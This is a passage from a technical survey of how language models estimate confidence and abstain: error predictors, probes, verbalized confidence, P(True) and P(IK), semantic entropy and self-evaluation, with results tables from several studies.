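The forest trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 points over the softmax, and adding unfamiliar data raised the gain to 7.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from BERT's mistakes on familiar questions.

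### How unfamiliar questions displace familiar ones

BERT's confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but it didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a softmax probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A system that used only the softmax had to apply the same threshold to both, so if it accepted these SQuAD answers, it also accepted the unfamiliar ones. To keep 80% accuracy overall, it had to set a higher threshold and reject many correct answers to SQuAD questions.

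At 80% accuracy, the softmax system answered roughly 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the unfamiliar ones, while the forest answered about 76% and 36%. Nearly all the additional answers were to familiar questions. The softmax system had rejected too many of these, since 92% of the answers it accepted on SQuAD were right, compared with 58% of the answers it accepted on unfamiliar questions.

When Kamath and colleagues trained and tested the forest only on SQuAD questions, or only on unfamiliar ones, it had almost no advantage over the softmax. The softmax ranked answers comparatively well within each group. Its overconfidence on unfamiliar questions caused problems when those answers were ranked against answers to SQuAD questions.

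BERT answered 39% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard correct answers. Kamath and colleagues trained another random forest to detect unfamiliar questions and used its output as the score for abstention. Coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%, about 10 points lower than with the softmax probability as the score.

### What the random forest relied on

Removing the softmax probabilities hurt the forest most, cutting its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Removing the passage length cut coverage to 51.7%, and removing the answer length barely changed it. A longer passage contains more possible answers, but its length can also indicate which dataset a question came from. Length would not help in this second way if the unfamiliar questions were about passages of ordinary length.

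The random forest beat the softmax probabilities for every pair of datasets, but by varying amounts. Training it on TriviaQA helped most on SearchQA, and vice versa, and both datasets use text from the web. Training on other datasets didn't help much on HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's unusual questions, though its short Wikipedia passages may also have made passage length less informative.

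Some of the forest's apparent mistakes were grading errors. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 high-confidence answers that had been marked wrong when NewsQA was the available data and TriviaQA was in the test. In 62 cases, BERT had given a valid alternative or a slightly different span of text that should have counted as correct.

### Dropout and its cost

Kamath and colleagues also ran BERT 30 times per question with dropout. Averaging the answer's probability over the runs raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 57.5%, slightly more than the forest had achieved without dropout. Giving the forest the mean and variance of these probabilities raised its coverage to 60.0%.

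Variance alone was a poor score, with coverage of only 24.5%. Variance is low whether every run gives an answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.10, so an unlikely answer can look certain. Dong and colleagues had found variance more useful than the parser's own probability, so how useful it is depends on the task.

Running the network 30 times with dropout on takes about 30 times as much computation as running it once, and it requires access to the network's internals. The random forest needs only BERT's output and a few simple measurements, so it can also work with a model available only as a service, if the service returns probabilities.

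### How calibration decays as the shift grows

Kamath and colleagues compared familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, but distribution shift can also vary in degree. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements by replacing a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values.

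Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
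| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images and under small shifts, then deteriorated. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction.

Ensembles held up best on images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the improvement, but it needs five times the computation and storage of a single network. Dropout needs no extra storage, but Ovadia and colleagues ran the network 128 times per image. On the advertising data, the ensemble had a slightly worse median ECE than the ordinary network but a better Brier score (0.366 compared with 0.385).

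### Is the data better spent on the answering model?

The comparison by Kamath and colleagues is directly relevant to in-weight training because they used the same 2,000 unfamiliar examples in two ways. Adding them to BERT's training data gave 51.8% coverage, and using them to train the forest gave 56.1%. The forest also gave higher coverage with every other amount of unfamiliar data they tried. The extra training improved BERT's accuracy on the dataset the examples came from, but generally not on the others.

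This result is evidence against simply adding varied data to the answering model's training, but not against label smoothing, the margin-based loss or the ordering penalty, which Kamath and colleagues did not test. Without passage length as an input, the forest only matched the coverage of the retrained BERT with the softmax. When both systems used dropout, the forest's lead in coverage was small at 80% accuracy (60.0% to 59.6%) and larger at 90% accuracy (35.0% to 30.4%).

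Retraining BERT worked better than the forest when the extra examples came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions. With retraining and the softmax, the AURC was 16.4, compared with 17.9 for the forest. On SearchQA, 2,000 examples raised BERT's accuracy from 18% to 60%. An error predictor can only withhold wrong answers, not correct them, so an engineer who can collect examples of the questions users will ask has good reason to train the answering model on them.

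Training BERT to recognise unanswerable questions made almost no difference. When Kamath and colleagues trained another version on SQuAD 2.0, the forest's AURC changed from 18.5 to 18.4, and the softmax's from 20.5 to 20.8. Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble answerable ones, so training on them exposes the model to little unfamiliar material.

### Error predictors for language models in new domains

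Recent error predictors for language models often take the model's internal activations as input. A simple predictor of this kind, usually linear, is called a probe. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new question by the position of its activations along that direction.

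They trained the probe on TriviaQA and compared it with a predictor that used only a numerical representation of the question's text, produced by a separate model. Averaged over the six language models they tested, the AUROC was:

| Test questions | Text of the question | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
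| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text-based predictor was slightly better on TriviaQA, but its performance dropped more on nearly every other dataset, probably because it had learned which trivia topics the model found hard. The probe worked well on other factual questions but was little better than chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. The result for simple sums complicates this explanation and points to multi-step reasoning as the obstacle. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contained useful information that the probe trained on TriviaQA missed.

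In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes similarly worked reasonably well on new datasets within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in new domains. A probe can still be useful after a change of task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a probe trained on simple true and false statements classified 80% of a language model's answers as true, but more than a third of those were wrong.

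Computer code gives a more direct comparison with the model's own confidence. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and then asked each model whether its program was correct. They compared the probability of "yes" with a probe trained to predict whether the program would pass its tests. The programs were in Python, C++ or Java, and the table gives the average AUROC when the test programs were in the same language as the probe's training data and when they were in another:

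| Model | Score | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probe was clearly better in the language it was trained on. In a new language, it lost most of its lead for Qwen3-Coder and nearly all of it for gpt-oss. The remaining lead for Qwen3-Coder was not statistically significant.

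Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right. The probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.699 on a set of programming puzzles. Its AUROC fell to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, when they applied it to practical tasks that use software libraries, while the model's confidence in its verdict had an AUROC of 0.552. They also tested a probe restricted to six directions that control the verdict. Its AUROC fell less than the ordinary probe's when the programming language changed, but it was higher in the new language only for Qwen3-Coder (0.728 compared with 0.668), and even for that model the restricted probe failed on the practical tasks.

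These probes mostly detected which problems were hard. When Campos and colleagues tried to pick out the correct programs among several written for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing between solutions.

More varied training data may make error predictors more robust. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from TriviaQA, their most varied dataset, usually carried over best to other datasets. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one language model to predict the errors of many others. This model predicted errors better than models trained only on their own answers and also improved selective prediction, but the result does not show that it would work in a new domain.

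## Training language models to estimate and state their confidence

An engineer can see an error predictor's score, but a person talking to a chatbot sees only the reply. If right and wrong answers sound equally confident, she cannot tell them apart. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers used the language model itself to express or estimate confidence. One adjusted a chatbot's wording to match its accuracy, another trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer, and a third tested whether language models can judge their own answers and predict which questions they will get right.

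### Matching a chatbot's wording to its accuracy

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook conversational model with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot answered TriviaQA questions without supporting text and got about 5% of them right. Three people judged whether each reply was right and whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident.

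All three judges gave the same verdict on correctness for 94% of a validation sample. They were unanimous about the wording for only 44%, mostly because ignorance and doubt were hard to tell apart. BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens, so it could not just reply "I don't know" and often added a guess or another fact.

To correct the wording, Mielke and colleagues first trained a small network, which they call a calibrator, to estimate the probability that a reply is right. Its inputs are BlenderBot's internal activations for the question and the reply. They trained it on BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 questions. A program labelled each reply by checking whether it contained an accepted answer.

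They then fine-tuned BlenderBot in two stages to control how confident its replies sounded. In the first stage, it learned to reproduce its own correct replies, with a marker in the input that indicated how confident each reply sounded. Changing the marker changed the style, but often the answer too. When the researchers requested confident wording, only 57% of BlenderBot's right answers stayed right. In the second stage, the model also received its original reply and a marker for keeping or changing the content, and 88% of the right answers stayed right. The judges rated 96% of the replies written with the "confident" marker as confident, and about 99% of those written with the other two markers as not confident.

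A rule connects the two parts by turning the calibrator's probability into a marker. Mielke and colleagues tried many thresholds on 1,000 questions and kept those that gave the highest share of right answers among confident replies. The system requests confident wording above a probability of 0.375 and doubtful wording below it. It never requests an admission of ignorance. These are the results on the other 3,793 test questions, with some counts worked out from the published percentages:

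| | Original BlenderBot | With controlled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of confident replies that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Wrong replies that sounded confident | about 917 | 44 |
| Right replies that sounded confident | about 145 | 28 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident wording became almost three times as reliable, but also much rarer. The threshold search encouraged this trade-off because it did not reward a larger number of confident replies. Most confident replies were still wrong because BlenderBot answered few questions correctly. The calibrator gave only 28 of the 4,793 test replies a probability of being correct above 0.5. Those 28 had an average probability of 0.61, and about half were right.

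The calibrator's ECE of 0.018 is weak evidence of its quality, because a constant estimate of 5% would have an ECE near zero on these questions. Its log loss was 0.165, compared with about 0.19 for such a constant, so it separated easier questions from harder ones. But a separate BERT model given only the text achieved 0.164, so access to BlenderBot's activations gave the calibrator no clear advantage.

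Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to paragraphs that make many claims. They sampled several paragraphs on a topic from a model and had another language model merge them into a summary that expressed more confidence in a claim if more of the samples contained it. They fine-tuned the first model on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward text that helps a reader make accurate forecasts. They reported that this made Llama 2 7B much better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

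### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer. In one example, GPT-3 answers 897 when asked for 952 − 55 and adds "Confidence: 61%". They kept the model's original answers fixed, so the training could change only the stated confidence.

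The main problem was what confidence to train on, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Lin and colleagues used arithmetic questions, which a program can generate and mark in any number. They divided addition, subtraction and similar tasks into about 100 sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. For each sub-task, they had GPT-3 answer 100 questions. The share it got right became the target confidence for all 100:

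target for sub-task T = right answers in T / questions asked in T

One training example asks for 57,368 rounded to the nearest 100. GPT-3 correctly answered 57,400, but the target confidence was only 19% because it usually failed at questions of this kind. Such targets are calibrated on average within each sub-task, but they don't indicate which of its questions are easier. A model that fits them too closely loses any ability to tell easier questions from harder ones. Lin and colleagues therefore ended training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples, when the Brier score on individual questions stopped improving.

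They compared the stated confidence with three alternatives. The first was the probability that GPT-3, without fine-tuning, assigned to its own answer. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to label its answers true or false and used the probability of "true". The third was a constant confidence, the one that worked best on the training questions.

They tested all of these on two kinds of new question. "Multi-answer" questions have several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. "Multiply-divide" questions have one answer but use other operations. Lower is better throughout, and the calibration error is an ECE with equal-sized bins:

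| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, Brier score | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, Brier score | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated as one of five words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
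| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence did best on the multi-answer questions. The answer's probability is a less reliable measure there because the model divides probability among many right answers, so each one gets a low probability. On multiply-divide questions, which don't have this problem, GPT-3's untrained probabilities had the best Brier score, and the stated numbers did no better than the constant.

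Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well. A stricter test is to compare it with a forecaster who knows only GPT-3's average accuracy on each test. The constant's scores imply that GPT-3 got about 26% of the training questions right, 58% of the multi-answer questions and 18% of the multiply-divide questions. The forecaster would therefore have Brier scores of about 0.244 on the multi-answer questions and 0.146 on the multiply-divide questions. Confidence stated in numbers scored better than this on the multi-answer questions but not on the multiply-divide questions, while confidence stated in words scored better only on the multiply-divide questions.

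GPT-3 was underconfident on the multi-answer questions because they were much easier than those it had trained on. When Lin and colleagues trained it on multiply-divide questions instead, where few targets exceeded 50%, the calibration error of its stated numbers on multi-answer questions rose to 0.407, slightly worse than the constant's 0.395. They suspect that GPT-3 states a percentage only if that exact number appeared in training.

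### What the stated confidence reflects

GPT-3 might have learned only surface rules, such as giving low confidence to questions with large numbers. To check, Lin and colleagues trained a simple model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model did worse than confidence stated in words on both tests, although the difference in Brier score on the multi-answer test was small (0.297 compared with 0.290).

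Lin et al. (2022) think GPT-3 already represented whether its answers were likely to be right, and that fine-tuning taught it to express this. Their best evidence is that with 50 examples in the prompt and no change to its parameters, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them alone which questions were difficult.

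Later work partly supports this explanation. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that, before any special training, two small base models could largely predict how another language model would grade their open-ended answers. Training on 160 examples further improved their calibration without lowering the quality of their answers. The evidence is limited because each condition had only one training run and all the judges were language models.

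*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read well-calibrated estimates of accuracy from a model's activations, but that the model's stated confidence follows an almost perpendicular direction. A model can therefore have a good estimate in its activations and still write "95%" after a doubtful answer. This fits the finding described in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that prompted models such as GPT-4 overstate their confidence.

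Lin and colleagues chose supervised training partly because OpenAI's interface made it easy, though they considered reinforcement learning more principled. Researchers now also combine the two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model on confidence targets before applying reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning has little variation to learn from if the model always states similar confidences.

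### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested how well base models could estimate their confidence with little or no extra training in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used four Anthropic models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and began with multiple-choice questions.

The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, but only when the prompt labelled the options with letters and let the model answer with a letter. Each option is then a single token, so its probability does not depend on the option's wording. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

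Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, even with 20 examples in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely. This matters for abstention because choosing "none of the above" requires a model to reject every listed answer, not just compare them as in an ordinary multiple-choice question.

These results apply to base models. Kadavath and colleagues found that a preference-trained version was poorly calibrated until they adjusted its temperature. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning improves accuracy but harms calibration.

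### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answers to open questions, which have no listed options. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability of the token for "true", which they call P(True), as the model's confidence in the whole answer, however long it was.

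They tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, mathematical word problems and programming. When the prompt contained the same six solved examples for every task, the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated. The model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a probability above 0.5. With 20 examples from the task being tested, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. These examples mainly improved calibration and did less to improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

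Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. If four of the five agree, for instance, the fifth is more likely to be wrong.

Larger models judged their own answers better, although their mistakes were harder to spot. Answers written by smaller models were easier for every model to judge. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* suggests size may not be decisive, since its models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested this more directly with recent models, including open ones from about 3 to 120 billion parameters, and found no systematic effect of size on how well confidence ranked the answers. But that comparison uses the best scoring method for each model and dataset, which could hide differences between sizes. Today's small models are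 also far more capable than those of 2022, so the 2022 and 2026 findings may both be correct.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) requires an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and marked them all. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained it on log loss, fine-tuning the rest of the model as well. For this question the total loss is

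−20 × ln p − 10 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 20/30, or 0.67. So although each label is only a yes or a no, the output learns the model's success rate on the question. This target is more precise than Lin and colleagues' because it belongs to one question and not to a whole group. It also costs 30 answers per question.

A high success rate does not always indicate knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could reach a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random.

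On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks, first after training on TriviaQA alone and then after training on every task listed except GSM8K. The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions with a success rate above one half from the rest:

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
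|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK)'s ranking of questions carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked questions more accurately on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. A system could still use P(IK) for arithmetic after choosing a new threshold on labelled examples. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 obtained by always predicting 0.5.

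Training on four other tasks raised the AUROC of P(IK) on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the errors changed from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so P(IK) was still not safe to use as a probability on that task.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training had not included such prompts. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints raised P(IK) on GSM8K problems, but misleading hints partly fooled the model.

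Researchers still often estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers repeatedly, even when they don't train an output on the results. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, estimates P(IK) as the share of correct answers among 20 samples.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

P(IK) could predict correct answers without any self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for every model. To test whether it reflected more than question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text. They then compared the models' average P(IK) on TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model was more confident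 on the questions that only it got right, but the gap was just five to seven percentage points.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with probes on three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on that model's activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. On full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted one model's success usually predicted another's.

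Ashuach and colleagues then restricted the test to questions where the two models' results differed. A model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in mathematics. The researchers suggest that whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on its own memory.

So P(IK) and similar scores seem to measure mainly how hard a question is for language models in general, though on factual questions they also carry some information about the particular model. This agrees with Mielke and colleagues' finding that BERT could predict BlenderBot's mistakes from the text. *Generalized Correctness Models* also found little benefit from using a model to predict its own correctness. An engineer who only wants to withhold likely mistakes can use question difficulty, and may not need the answering model to estimate it.

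### From a confidence to a decision

None of these three methods makes a model abstain. GPT-3 still answers 897 when it adds "Confidence: 61%". A system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would return this answer and one with a threshold of 0.75 would withhold it, but Lin and colleagues' training does not include a threshold.

Kadavath and colleagues applied a threshold outside the model, keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were right far more often than the full set. Mielke and colleagues built their threshold into the system, but it changes only the wording, so the reader is warned but still gets the wrong answer. When BlenderBot wrongly identified a Garron as a type of lizard, the controlled version replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

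Recent chat models can apply a threshold themselves if the prompt lets them abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded their confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, and this effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested. They fitted a curve to these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

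One experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it read new questions. Adding the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting that difference made it abstain more often.

However, the implicit threshold may not suit the user. The prompt in this experiment warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advised the models that it was better to be "safe than sorry". But Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. In another experiment, they put a numerical threshold in the prompt, and the models used their confidence to follow it. The confidence the models stated in words helped predict when they would abstain, but it separated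 right answers from wrong ones less well than their token probabilities did.

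## From listed answers to free text

A classifier can divide its probability among ten classes because the list of classes is complete. Jiang and colleagues used a similar list of candidate answers to turn a language model's probabilities into a confidence. A chat model that writes its own answer has no such list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, too many for anyone to add up the probabilities of all those that give the right answer.

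### Length and wording

A language model assigns a probability to every text, the product of its tokens' probabilities, but this number is a poor measure of confidence because it falls with length. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the two-token answer and reject a ten-token sentence that makes the same claim. In a candidate set, the answers are often about equally long, so dividing each answer's probability by the set's total removes much of this effect.

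The model also has to divide its probability among all the wordings of an answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes a model that is uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". Each sentence may have a probability below 0.5, although the model is certain about the city.

Listing the options does not fully solve this problem. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, Addison practises for his driving test for months, and the question is what he is like. The right option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04. Paraphrasing it as "dedicated" raised this to 0.94, while "dedication" got 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. These figures add up to 1.48, so each probably comes from a separate comparison with the other options. With a threshold of 0.5, the choice between "devoted" and "dedicated" would have decided whether the system answered.

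Free text also makes answers harder to mark. Jiang and colleagues left free-form questions out of their study because they had no reliable way to recognise correct paraphrases. Later researchers accepted approximate marking. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded a cut-off, and others used a second model to judge answers. Marking mistakes affect every calibration and ranking score computed from the marks.

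### Adding up paraphrases

Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wording by adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each candidate answer. They translated each candidate into German and back, which produced up to 100 versions, and kept the five most frequent. They then divided each candidate's sum by the total for all candidates.

Using paraphrases of the candidate answers lowered the fine-tuned model's ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on the ordinary multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on MMLU. On extractive questions, the ECE stayed at 0.114. Using more than ten paraphrases brought little further improvement. The method doesn't require the model to generate extra answers, but it has to score every paraphrase, and it still starts from a list of candidates. Five paraphrases cover only a small part of the ways to write a full sentence.

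### Dividing by length

Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

With the geometric mean, ten tokens at 0.9 score 0.9, the same as two. But this score is not the probability of any event, and it can be high even when one word is a guess. Suppose a sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and one, the name of a city, at 0.30. The product is 0.27, which reflects the doubt about the city, but the geometric mean is 0.88. Adding predictable words around the name would raise the mean further.

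Kuhn and colleagues point out that length normalisation assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, whose reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where nearly all the reference answers are a word or a short phrase.

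### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues dealt with wording more directly by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question.
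3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

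Kuhn and colleagues print a slightly different formula for estimating this quantity from samples. It averages −ln p(c) over the distinct meanings, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For Paris and London it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, so it is not unbiased, although they call it that. It may still rank questions well, since a model that produces many different meanings gets a high score under either formula.

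They tested the method on OPT, an open family of base models, with ten samples per question. For the largest version, with 30 billion parameters, they report these results:

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
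| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Just counting the meanings worked reasonably well on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy also ranked answers better than ordinary entropy and far better than P(True), the model's own true-or-false judgement. But the comparison with P(True) used smaller models and fewer examples in the prompt than Kadavath and colleagues did, so it may understate what P(True) can do.

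Sampling takes most of the computation, since generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much as generating one. Grouping them adds little because the smaller model compares a pair of answers faster than the main model writes one token. The grouping was also fairly reliable, matching human labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Semantic entropy ranks answers by uncertainty but doesn't give a probability of being right, so setting a threshold for it requires labelled examples. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If all ten samples name the same wrong city, the entropy is zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that semantic entropy measures only one part of uncertainty, the spread of answers under one model. The other part is uncertainty about whether that model is the right one,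 which is very hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters. Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is right, as when a model asked for any prime number below 100 gives ten different primes.

### Choosing among the model's own answers

Base models are often well calibrated when they choose between lettered options. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this calibration by having the model write the options itself. They sampled four answers to each question, removed duplicates, listed the rest under letters and asked the model which was correct. For example, a model asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds might have to choose between "They will grow in your stomach", "They will be digested and pass through you", "You will get sick" and "You will die".

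Unlike the options in an exam question, the answers a model samples may include two that are right, which then share the probability so that each looks doubtful. The answers may also all be wrong, and the model must still pick one. Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" for the case where every answer is wrong. To keep right answers from sharing the probability, they used the letters only to select an answer, then showed the model that answer alone and asked whether it was correct. Their final score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "none of the above". Averaging over all possible orders of the options, to remove any effect of order, changed the results little.

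They tested several scores with Google's PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy varies because each score also selects which of the sampled answers to return:

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 48.2% | 0.398 |
| The same, normalised for length | 52.8% | 0.501 |
| Choice by letter | 58.3% | 0.532 |
| Choice by letter, scored by "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 |
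| Yes-or-no question about each answer | 59.1% | 0.738 |
| Combined score | 58.1% | 0.753 |

The probability of the text did worse than chance, so a system that used it to abstain would have withheld right answers more readily than wrong ones. Popular misconceptions probably contributed to this, because a sentence that many people have written is likely whether or not it is true. The combined score ranked answers best, but the yes-or-no question did almost as well alone. Averaged over all rates of abstention, the two were practically tied, so turning the question into a multiple-choice test added little to asking the model about each answer.

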